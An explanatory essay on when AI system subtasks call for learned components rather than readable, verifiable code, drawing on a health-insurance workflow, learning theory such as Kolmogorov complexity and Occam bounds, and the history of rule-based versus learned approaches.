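# Predicting which subtasks need learned components and which can be written as verifiable code

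## The question, the terms and a worked example

Most software that uses artificial intelligence combines ordinary program code, which a programmer can read line by line, with neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. Programmers usually set the weights with a training procedure rather than by hand. The most common procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text, and it can write both prose and code.

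People building a system that mixes code with learned components first divide the work into subtasks, parts with their own inputs and outputs that can be built and tested separately. They then give each subtask either a coded component, whose behaviour is written in readable program code, or a learned component, whose behaviour is determined by weights fitted to data. They mostly choose between the two by habit or by trial. The question here is whether they can predict which kind a subtask needs from its properties.

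### An insurance decision in four steps

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, give a small example from American health insurance. Before an insurer pays for an expensive drug, it often demands "prior authorization", a review of whether the patient qualifies. The drugs in this case are GLP-1 agonists, the family of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes semaglutide. The input is a free-text summary of the patient's chart, and the program does four things with it:

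1. An LLM reads the text and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, the latest A1c (a blood test of average sugar level), the body-mass index (BMI), and whether "step therapy" has failed, meaning that the patient has already tried the insurer's preferred cheaper treatments without success.
2. Code checks that the extracted values are plausible and sends suspicious ones to a person.
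3. Code applies the coverage rule. Approve if the patient has type 2 diabetes. Otherwise approve if the BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed. Otherwise deny.
4. Code logs the decision and the version number of the rule.

The coverage rule is very easy to program. It depends on three yes-or-no facts (BMI matters only through the threshold of 30), so there are eight possible kinds of patient. The rule approves five and denies three. A clerk could list all eight decisions and compare them with the insurer's policy. The policy serves as the specification, a statement of correct output that is precise enough to check the code against. A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the specification, while a proof establishes that the result is right for every possible input. Tests usually cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, but here eight tests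 cover all of them and so amount to a proof.

Sorting a list is a more typical case. In *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025) specify that the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input. Because there are infinitely many lists, tests can't cover them all, and a proof has to reason about all of them at once. Arnania et al. also warn that writing a complete specification is often as hard as writing the code, or harder. The coverage rule avoids this difficulty because its specification and its code are nearly the same three lines.

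A practical advantage of readable code is that people can find mistakes by reading it, and the example accidentally contains one. The specification that Trooskens and colleagues print checks that the BMI lies between 10 and 100. The compiled code omits this check and instead tests whether the A1c lies between 3 and 20, although the coverage rule uses BMI and not A1c. If the LLM dropped a decimal point and turned a BMI of 27.4 into 274, the code would approve a patient without diabetes whose step therapy had failed, where the policy requires a denial. A reader who compares the two listings can find the mistake in about a minute.

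The extraction step cannot be read in this way. It is needed because, as *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* explains, clinical notes hold medical facts that are missing from the structured parts of the record, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory data, and the notes are often long and disorganized. Step-therapy failure is one example, since a prescription record shows that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient took it. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes refines glucagon-like peptide-1 initiation* describes an LLM that reads notes to determine this and sorts patients into "taking", "not started" and "not taking".

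The usual way to do the extraction in code is with a regular expression, or regex, a pattern that matches text of a given shape, such as the word "nodule" followed by a number and "mm". In *PHENO-RAG*, Celsa, Giuffrè and colleagues (2025) built a careful set of these for Italian reports on liver-cancer patients. Their program decided whether a condition was present by looking for its name and then for a negating word ("no", "absent", "without") within three words on either side. This rule misses the negation in "no evidence on the latest scan of portal vein thrombosis" because the "no" is too far away. In "no fever, portal vein thrombosis confirmed", it wrongly applies the "no" to the thrombosis. A wider window fixes the first error but makes the second kind more common.

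On 100 reports that physicians had labelled by hand, the regex patterns were nearly as good as an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, at extracting numbers. Agreement with the physicians was 0.87 for regex and 0.90 for the LLM, where 1 is perfect. For clinical concepts, such as whether the cancer had spread, the F1 scores were 0.62 and 0.85. F1 combines the share of a program's positive findings that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is also 1. The reports came from one hospital network whose software generates a standard draft for doctors to edit, which probably raised the regex scores. Even so, the result suggests that code can handle part of the extraction step and that the rest needs a learned model. BMI is like the numbers in these reports, so a rule might well find it, but the diabetes diagnosis and the step-therapy history are more like the clinical concepts.

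Larger systems are divided in the same way. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) describes a tool that updates old software packages. The tool has about 4,300 lines of ordinary Python, 230 lines of interface to an LLM, and about 3,600 lines of prompt templates and reference documentation. These line counts exaggerate the role of code because they leave out the LLM's weights, but they do show how much of a working AI system is conventional programming.

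### Form and production

A component's form (readable code or weights) is separate from its origin (a person wrote it, a search procedure found it, an LLM generated it, or gradient descent fitted it). The terms "learned" and "coded" conflate the two because they sound like a contrast between training and programming.

Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* surveys methods that learn a function from examples, as machine learning does, but express it as a program. One of them produced a classifier that uses tracking data to decide whether a laboratory mouse is sniffing another mouse. Roughly, the program labels the behavior a sniff if the two mice are close together or if their accelerations differ only slightly. The method learned both the program's structure and the numbers in it. A biologist can read the program and disagree with it. Its accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural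 network on the same task.

Weights can come from a written description. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a developer writes a sentence such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention", and a neural network turns it into a file of weights in 2.33 seconds. The file adapts a small LLM to that one job. The developer doesn't have to collect emails or train anything, because Zhang and colleagues had already trained the network that generates the weights, using ten million synthetic examples. They also cite older work that compiles formal program code directly into a network's weights.

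| How the component came about | Readable code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the rules | Text patterns for liver-cancer reports (Celsa and colleagues) | Networks compiled from formal code (work cited by Zhang and colleagues) |
| A procedure fitted it to examples of the task | The mouse-sniffing program (Chaudhuri) | The neural network that scored 0.89 on the same mice |
| A neural network produced it from a description | The insurance workflow (Trooskens and colleagues) | The email classifier (Zhang and colleagues) |

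The insurance example is confusing because it uses LLMs in two ways. An LLM wrote the code for the coverage rule once, and people could inspect that code before it was applied to any patient. An LLM also reads every incoming chart, and its weights produce the output each time. Only the chart reader is a learned component, because the coverage rule runs as code regardless of who or what wrote it.

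Form, meaning whether a subtask is done by code or by learned weights, is the property that matters for safety. People can read code and sometimes prove it correct, but they mostly can't do either with weights. Chaudhuri notes that formal verification of neural networks has scaled only to fairly small models, so each subtask moved from weights into code gives outsiders one more part of the system they can check.

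### What it means to resist hand-coding

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a much-cited 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, states that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot effectively express the desired behaviour without depending on external data. This is a fair description, but it is close to circular as a prediction, since the usual way to find out whether logic can "effectively" express something is to try.

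A usable definition has to name something measurable. Take a subtask, an amount of effort *e* and a limit *t* on the computing time per answer. Let *A*<sub>code</sub>(*e*, *t*) be the accuracy of the best code anyone has produced within those limits, and *A*<sub>learned</sub>(*e*, *t*) the accuracy of the best learned component. The gap is

*G*(*e*, *t*) = *A*<sub>learned</sub>(*e*, *t*) − *A*<sub>code</sub>(*e*, *t*)

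and the subtask resists hand-coding if *G* exceeds some margin fixed beforehand. The "hand" in the phrase is a relic, because code from an LLM or a search procedure counts as well. With a margin of 0.05, mouse-sniffing does not resist hand-coding.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this gap directly. Physicians read 622 notes from Japanese clinics and wrote regular expressions for the patterns they found. The study then compared those rules with several LLMs on 151 further notes. One of the LLMs was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which was given 18 worked examples. The rules scored 0.926 and Claude 0.945 for fatigue and muscle or joint pain, 0.437 and 0.755 for vaccination history, and 0.168 and 0.895 for the date when symptoms began. The gap was larger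 where the wording varied more, since doctors describe fatigue in much the same words but write dates in many different ways.

The last of those figures deserves some suspicion, because part of the 0.73 gap probably reflects how much work went into the rules. A note might give the onset as "yesterday morning", which the program must combine with the date of the visit. A programmer with a good date library and another week could probably handle that. The definition includes effort, *e*, because without it we can't tell how much of a gap is due to the limits of code and how much to unfinished work.

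It also means that the answer changes as writing code takes less labour. A judgement from 2010 that some subtask "needs machine learning" was based on what a few programmers could manage in a few months. If an LLM can write and test a thousand special cases in an afternoon, *A*<sub>code</sub> rises for the same budget, which closes the gaps that were due to labour costs. The gaps that remain are evidence about the subtask, and so far there are many. When Zhang and colleagues gave 100 everyday text functions to an LLM that wrote Python for them, the programs passed all four test cases for 30 functions, none for 33, and some for the rest. Learned components are getting cheaper too, so the gap can also widen.

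### What might predict it

Three properties are the obvious candidates.

*Perceptual ambiguity* is the degree to which the meaning of raw input (pixels, sound, free text) cannot be determined by any rule people can state. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with urgent messages. A note that a paper is due at 11:59 and its PDF still will not compile is urgent but contains none of the usual alarm words. An advertisement for the last day of a sale contains one but is not urgent. Readers can tell the two apart instantly but would struggle to write down how. Other text is unclear even to readers. Yoshihara and colleagues found many of the LLM's errors in notes like "Diarrhea, nausea negative", where it is unclear whether "negative" applies to both symptoms or only to nausea, and even experts would struggle to agree. This second kind of ambiguity lowers the best accuracy that either code or learned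 weights can reach, so it should not count as a reason to prefer weights.

*Specification length* is how much someone must write down to state what counts as correct. The coverage rule takes three lines. For extraction, the request is short ("does this patient have diabetes?"), but a full statement of which wordings count as a yes would be enormous. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, discuss a class of text functions that are easy to describe but difficult to implement with rules. A description can be short when its reader fills in the rest, but even trained readers fill it in differently. The three physicians in the Japanese study at first disagreed about what "fever" meant when a note gave no temperature, and had to settle on a common definition. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) makes a similar distinction between steps that must run exactly as specified and steps whose correct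 output is underdetermined.

Specification length differs from program length, which is the size of the shortest program that does the subtask well enough in the computing time available. Sorting, for example, can be specified in one sentence but needs a somewhat longer program. Specification length also overlaps with perceptual ambiguity. If a thousand phrasings can express one fact, whether to call the input ambiguous or the specification long is partly a matter of taste, and a study that measures only one of the two may be detecting effects of the other.

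*Data availability* is the supply of examples with correct answers. Training depends on these examples, which can be hard to obtain. Yoshihara's team had 2,020 candidate notes but only had the resources to annotate 802. People who write rules also use examples, as the physicians did, and the task no longer fixes how many are available. Deng and colleagues use large "teacher" models to generate training examples from the written description, then fit a small model to them in about a minute. Where a teacher model already handles the subject well, a shortage of data may be of little help in predicting whether a subtask needs a learned component.

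Two more properties are needed to account for the evidence. The first is *computing time*. A short program could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but it would take too long to choose even its first move. A network that estimates who is winning can therefore be useful, even though the board is unambiguous and the rules fit on a page.

The other is the *ease of checking an answer*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls this the most predictive feature of what neural networks can learn to do well. A task is easy to check in this sense if a system can restart it, attempt it many times, and get an automatic score for each attempt. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* repeats his slogan that traditional software automates what people can specify and neural networks automate what people can verify, and cautions that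 verification may turn out harder than training the models. The slogan oversimplifies, because an automatic score helps code just as much. An LLM or a search procedure can write a hundred programs and keep the one that passes. Easy checking therefore makes a subtask easier to automate with either code or a learned component, and is not by itself a reason to choose the learned component. In the insurance example, a range check would catch a BMI of 274 but not a 31 that should have been 27, which somebody would have to check against the chart.

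## What theory says about short programs, long programs and data

Program length is a practical version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea separately in the 1960s. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a string of *n* ones. A short loop can print the string, and the only part of the program that grows is the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write down. A million ones therefore need about 20 bits plus a fixed number for the loop.

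Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. For the rest, the shortest program is roughly a print instruction followed by the string. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

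Kolmogorov complexity also applies to programs that turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is such a program, with nearly all of its length in the weights. The measure therefore distinguishes programs by their length, regardless of whether they consist of code or weights. This is relevant to learned components because, in practice, people can write and check short programs but have mostly obtained very long ones by training.

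### Sorting, chess and cats

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is a poor guide to some subtasks. It works for sorting, which can be specified in one sentence and done quickly by a short program.

Chess also has a short specification, which is to follow the rules and never pick a move that worsens the result the player could force. A short program can meet it by exhaustive search, but Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) estimates that perfect play would take roughly 10<sup>60</sup> steps. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, that is 10<sup>42</sup> seconds, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old. A table with the best move for every position would give each move at once but would be far too big to store. Practical programs for chess and Go fall between these extremes, and the strongest chess engines combine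 search with a trained network that scores positions. Nobody knows a short program that plays as well in the same time.

Recognising a cat in a photograph is different because the specification is long. Nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show a cat. The question "is there a cat in this picture?" is short only because the reader already knows what cats look like. Chaitin used the same idea in 1974 to explain why computers could not yet see or use language, saying that "the programs would be too long". This was a guess, but it fits what has happened since. Computers now do both, with very long programs made up mostly of weights.

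A chess network and a cat network are both large files of numbers, but the information in them comes from different places. A program can learn chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Anyone with the rules, the training code and the same random seed could in principle regenerate the weights, so they have a short description however large the file is. They store the results of a long computation. The facts about cats have to come from pictures of cats, or from another model trained on them. The supply of data therefore predicts less for a subtask like chess, where a lack of labelled examples doesn't prevent training. Faster computers may also make plain search good enough for chess, though they won't by themselves help anyone write a cat recogniser.

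### How much data a program of a given length needs

Suppose someone chooses a program because it gives the right answer on a set of examples. How many examples justify trusting it on new inputs? A standard answer comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant began in 1984. It assumes that the examples are independent random draws from some source and that new inputs will come from the same source. Let the candidates be all programs of *L* bits, and call a program bad if its error rate on new inputs is above ε. The proof, which Aaronson gives in a slightly more general form, is short:

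1. A bad program gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all *n* right with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ε*n*</sup>.
2. There are at most 2<sup>*L*</sup> bad programs, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most 2<sup>*L*</sup>e<sup>−ε*n*</sup>.
3. Set this equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε.

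The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program of *L* bits that fits all *n* examples has an error rate of at most

ε = (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

This is often called an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts.

With δ = 0.01, an 800-bit rule (about 100 characters of code) that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most about 5.6%. A program of a million bits needs about 12.4 million examples for the same guarantee. A million bits is only about 3,000 lines of code, or 62,500 weights of 16 bits each, which would be a tiny network by current standards.

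The insurance rule from the previous section is an easy case. Eight kinds of patient allow only 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to pick one out. Any rule that agreed with 1,000 past decisions would have an error rate of at most about 1%. A program that only stores the answers to *n* yes-or-no examples is the opposite case. It needs at least *n* bits, so the bound on its error rate is more than 69%, which is worse than tossing a coin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that a program described in far fewer bits than there are examples is unlikely to have matched random labels by luck. *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (2022) makes the converse point that any procedure that reliably finds a compact description of its training labels is a learning procedure.

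The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it does not show that long programs always need a lot of data. A network with a million 16-bit weights would need about 198 million examples for the 5.6% guarantee, but networks with more weights than training examples often do well on new inputs. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls guarantees of this kind "vacuous" for complex classes of programs. It also describes a refinement that gives each program its own guarantee, based on the length of its description in a language fixed beforehand. A large network with a short description would then get a good guarantee, if someone could find that description.

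Length also matters here only because it determines the number of candidates. Suppose an LLM writes 100 programs before seeing the test examples, and a developer keeps one that passes every test. With 100 candidates instead of 2<sup>*L*</sup>, about 165 examples give the 5.6% guarantee, even if each program is a million bits long. The LLM's earlier training replaces some 12 million examples that the guarantee would otherwise require for programs of that length. Human programmers likewise narrow the candidates by understanding what the code is for, so they don't need millions of examples to write 3,000 lines of Python.

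Aaronson considers the theory's most serious drawback to be its assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the examples. If a hospital changes the template for its notes, the guarantee for a program chosen on the old notes no longer holds. A proof of correctness does not rely on this assumption.

The other limit is that a short program can exist but be infeasible to find from examples. Encryption is the clearest case. A cipher is a short, fast program with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can produce unlimited examples of its input and output. By the Occam bound, any program of similar length that fits enough of these examples is probably nearly right. But finding one would amount to breaking the cipher, so if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, no feasible training procedure will succeed, even with unlimited data. Someone who has the key can write the component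 in a few lines.

### What nobody can prove about program length

The Occam bound relates a program's length to data. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studies when a long program is unavoidable. He considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit, with unlimited time, memory and data. A program has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

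Every predictor fails on some sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite of its guess, and this program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would also have a complexity below *n*, and the predictor would fail on a sequence it is supposed to be able to learn.

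Legg's result is about general predictors, and a simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that looks for repetition will learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever. Legg also proves that the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. If some program writes the first *n* digits of a sequence in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for all large *n*, then one fixed, simple predictor eventually learns that sequence. This predictor runs every program up to a certain length, so it is too slow to be practical. Legg's result makes it plausible that a component meant to handle almost anything has to be large, but it gives no reason to think that any particular subtask, such as reading a medical chart, is one of the hard cases.

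Legg's other main result is a limit on proof. Predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity exist, but in any consistent formal system there is a complexity level beyond which this cannot be proved of any specific predictor. Legg estimates this level at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of the formal system and the computer. Narrower claims about a large predictor, such as that its output always stays within some range, can still be provable.

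The argument has the same structure as an earlier theorem of Chaitin's, which starts from Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer that no English phrase of fewer than a billion characters can define" seems to define that integer in far fewer than a billion characters. Chaitin's version replaces phrases with programs. If a formal system could prove, for every *n*, that some particular string has complexity greater than *n*, then a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes such a fact, and print the string. This program needs only about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits plus a constant, but the string it prints is supposed to need more than *n*. That is a contradiction for large *n*, so the proofs cannot exist, even though nearly all long strings are complex.

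On the usual reading, the limit reflects how much information the system's axioms contain, but Raatikainen (1998) argues that it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to encode programs. The limit exists either way, which is what matters for predicting which subtasks need learning. Finding a short program that works proves that one exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and past a certain length no proof can rule one out. Chaitin remembers students at Columbia University in the early 1960s competing to write the shortest program for each exercise. They realised they would need a proof to be sure that a 28-instruction program for printing prime numbers was the shortest, and they never found even a first approach to one.

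Real subtasks differ slightly because they have a time limit and a finite test set. In principle, one could run every program of up to *L* bits for the allowed time and check whether any passed. In practice, there are too many programs to try. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits (roughly 12 characters), and a computer testing a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to get through them. This is another reason the definition of "resists hand-coding" should mention effort. The best available evidence that a subtask has no short program is that capable people or machines have looked hard and not found one.

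There are a few exceptions. Aaronson notes that no program of any length can play perfect chess on an *n*-by-*n* board in time that grows only as a power of *n*. This result concerns perfect play on ever larger boards, so it does not rule out a short program that plays strongly on the standard 8-by-8 board.

### Noisy labels and simple rules

So far the correct answers have been fixed, but in many datasets they are partly random. Whether a released prisoner will commit another crime within two years depends on things that have not happened yet, such as whether the person finds a job. Statisticians call this randomness label noise. A program can then fit all the examples only by memorizing the noise, and the guarantee becomes weaker. The error rate on new inputs can exceed the error rate on the examples by up to √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)). For the 800-bit rule and 10,000 examples, that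 is 16.7 percentage points instead of 5.6. Getting back to 5.6 takes about 89,000 examples. Noise favours short programs because it increases the number of examples needed for each bit of program length.

Label noise also reduces how much a longer program can gain. Suppose one model is wrong 5% of the time and a simpler one is wrong 10% of the time. If a random 20% of the labels are flipped, the measured error rates become 23% and 26%, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. Models that were clearly worse than the best one now look almost as good by any available measurement.

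The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that when this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model. In the paper's simplest illustration, there are 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly optimal. If the simple models were a random selection of 526 of these, they would almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1% were nearly optimal, the selection would have to be about ten times larger. The paper acknowledges that simple models are not a random selection, so its more realistic theorems assume instead that for every good complex model there is a simple one that behaves much like it. Most of these conditions are hard to check. But the paper suggests that if several quite different learning methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, the Rashomon set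 is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple rule.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, link such large sets to label noise. Noise makes the measured error of every model more variable, so complex models do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. Analysts who notice this switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the candidates are good. Adding noise to four real datasets reduced the best depth for a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions). In a separate test on 12 datasets, flipping up to 25% of labels increased the number of nearly optimal trees on average. The team says the connection rests mostly on experiments and has no tight proof. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that, however complicated the process behind the data, a complicated model will still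 tend to fit the noise if the labels are noisy.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. None of the complex methods her team tried did better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The simpler model also let the power company's engineers see what it was doing, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

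*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compared 1R, a program that bases its whole prediction on the single most useful column of a table, with C4, a leading program for learning decision trees. On 16 datasets, 1R's rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, and only 3.1 points less if two datasets are left out. On heart disease, 1R scored 73.4% and C4 scored 73.6%.

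The two exceptions were chess endgames, where 1R scored 67.6% and C4 scored 99.2%, and soybean diseases, where they scored 81.0% and 97.5%. The chess result fits the noise explanation, because the outcome of an endgame under best play has no randomness, so a more complex rule can keep improving accuracy. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since some patterns are simple even without it. C4 classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous with 100% accuracy, so those labels had little or no noise, and 1R still scored 98.4%.

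Small differences in accuracy can matter too, as Tapio Elomaa argued in *In Defense of C4.5*, a reply to Holte. On one thyroid dataset, 1R scored 97.2% and C4 scored 99.1%, so 1R made about three times as many errors.

All of Holte's datasets were tables, so they are limited evidence about code in general. People had already converted each patient, plant or chess position into columns with clear meanings, and a chess expert had designed the endgame table's columns to make learning easier. In many AI systems, converting the input into such columns is the step that needs a learned component.

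### Applying the theory to a subtask

Noisy labels and ambiguous inputs have opposite effects on the choice between code and learning, though people call both "messy data". When labels are noisy, the input does not determine the answer, so no component can be very accurate and a short rule often does about as well as anything. A perceptually ambiguous input does determine the answer, but only through a rule too long for anyone to state, so a long program can be far more accurate than a short one. Rudin makes much the same distinction. A photograph that contains a chair will always contain one. Large neural networks dominate vision and language, where labels are fixed in this way, but they have made no difference on many noisy problems.

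Label noise does not make short rules competitive with networks when the input is raw pixels. If a network is wrong about cats 5% of the time and a handwritten pixel rule is wrong 45% of the time, flipping a random fifth of the labels raises their error rates to 23% and 47%. The gap falls from 40 points to 24, which is still large. The argument by Semenova and her co-authors depends on having a simple model that roughly imitates the complex one, and nobody has one for pixels.

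A developer can often tell the two problems apart before building anything by asking two qualified people to label the same inputs separately. If they disagree a lot, the labels are noisy or the specification is unfinished, and a bigger model won't fix either. If they agree but can't explain how they decide, a learned component is probably the better choice. This test doesn't work for predictions about the future, because two experts can agree and both be wrong, so the comparison of several learning methods is more useful for those.

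Theory gives its firmest predictions where the input is small and structured. Any yes-or-no decision based on *k* yes-or-no facts fits in a table of 2<sup>*k*</sup> bits. The insurance rule needs 8 bits and a rule with ten facts needs 1,024, so code is certainly enough for either, provided that someone can say what each entry should be. With 20 facts the table has about a million entries, and finding some regularity helps. For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, the table would need about 10<sup>30</sup> bits. Table size is no longer a useful guide at that scale, because a short program for the decision might or might not exist.

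In the insurance workflow, then, we can predict from theory alone that code is enough for the coverage rule and for the range check, which is no harder. The evidence that reading the chart requires a learned component comes instead from experiments like those of Celsa's and Yoshihara's teams, since theory alone can't predict it.

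## Fields in which rules and learning competed for decades

For most subtasks, theory does not settle whether to use rules or learning, so this section looks at what happened when people tried both. In several fields of AI, some groups spent decades writing rules by hand while rival groups developed methods that learn from data. This evidence is observational, because nobody assigned subtasks to the two approaches at random, but it reflects thousands of person-years of work, far more than any experiment could fund.

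### Expert systems

An expert system applies many if-then rules that its builders collected by interviewing specialists. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built one called MYCIN in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists rated its treatment plans acceptable 65% of the time. Five Stanford medical faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%.

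Several hundred rules were therefore enough to get from findings to a prescription. But a doctor had to supply the findings by typing answers to a long series of questions, which could take half an hour, and hospitals never adopted the program. The doctor had to turn a messy case into a list of facts, as an LLM does in the insurance workflow.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, later called XCON, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers as long lists of parts. The program went into daily use, checking that each list was complete and working out how the parts fitted together. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year along with the products. It was expensive to maintain, but machine learning didn't replace it. Companies still do most product configuration with rules and constraint solvers, which are programs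 that search for a combination meeting a list of conditions.

The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the difficulty of getting rules out of experts the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". It was at its worst in Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project, started in 1984, to write down common sense. By 2017 his team had spent well over 1,000 person-years on roughly 25 million rules and assertions. LLMs, trained on text that people wrote for other reasons, now answer everyday questions far beyond what Cyc's staff covered. The gap can't be measured precisely because Lenat's company published few results on shared tests.

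XCON and Cyc both had very long specifications. XCON's covered a finite list of products, and an engineer could look up whether a given cable fitted a given cabinet, but there is no comparable catalogue of the common sense that Cyc needed.

### Speech, translation and images

In the 1970s several groups with US defence funding tried to recognise speech by coding what linguists knew about sounds, words and grammar. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM used hidden Markov models instead. These treat speech as a chain of hidden states, each with some probability of producing a given sound, and IBM estimated the probabilities from recordings. Such models were standard by the end of the 1980s, although people still designed the acoustic measurements and wrote the pronunciation dictionaries by hand. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the part that scores sounds with a deep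 neural network, which cut the word error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both the old and new parts were learned, so the drop shows the gain from a better kind of learning, not the gap between learning and rules.

Machine translation changed more slowly. SYSTRAN sold programs made of dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and governments used them for decades. In the early 1990s IBM built Candide, the first respectable learned translator. It inferred how French and English words correspond from the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Graders in US government tests found Candide's English more fluent than SYSTRAN's but less faithful to the original. Google, which had the largest translation service, relied on SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007, about 15 years after Candide appeared. It then switched to its own statistical system, and in 2016 it began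 moving to a neural network. Google's engineers reported that the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the statistical system.

For images, the turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. The organisers supplied 1.2 million labelled pictures for training, and a program could make five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that was wrong 15.3% of the time, while the next best entry was wrong 26.2% of the time. Both entries used learning, although people often describe the result as learning beating rules. The runner-up applied a trained classifier to hand-coded features, which are formulas that summarise the edges and textures in each patch of an image. The network did better because it learned the features as well.

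### Moravec's observation and the Bitter Lesson

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained that perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for a very short time. People are therefore extremely good at seeing but mostly unaware of how they do it.

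This would explain why people can agree on an answer without being able to explain it, which the previous section described as a sign that a subtask needs a learned component. The observation fits speech and vision well, but the pattern may partly reflect which tasks people choose to discuss. Adding a column of figures is easy for children and computers alike, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, so neither makes an interesting example. Nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks and checked how often a task is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

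Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward), gives a different explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers keep building their knowledge of a field into their systems, which helps for a few years. Then computers become much cheaper, and a general method that can use the extra computation overtakes those systems. His cases include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

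Sutton argues that two general methods, learning and search, beat hand-written knowledge of a subject. Search is ordinary code, often a short program that does a vast amount of searching, so he is not claiming that learned components beat code. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) describes the chess case as Sutton does, as brute-force search on special hardware defeating approaches based on human knowledge.

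Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, replied within days that the winning systems contain plenty of human knowledge. For example, people designed the structure of image-recognition networks so that they treat a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right corner. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling objected that computation is useful only with enough data, which self-play can supply for Go but not for medicine.

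Both replies seem right, but neither overturns the historical pattern, which has continued. The newsletter Import AI (2026) applies Sutton's argument to a test in which Anthropic asked its models to operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks by itself, and people working with it needed 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one by itself in under ten minutes. The newsletter attributes the improvement to scaling up a general-purpose model.

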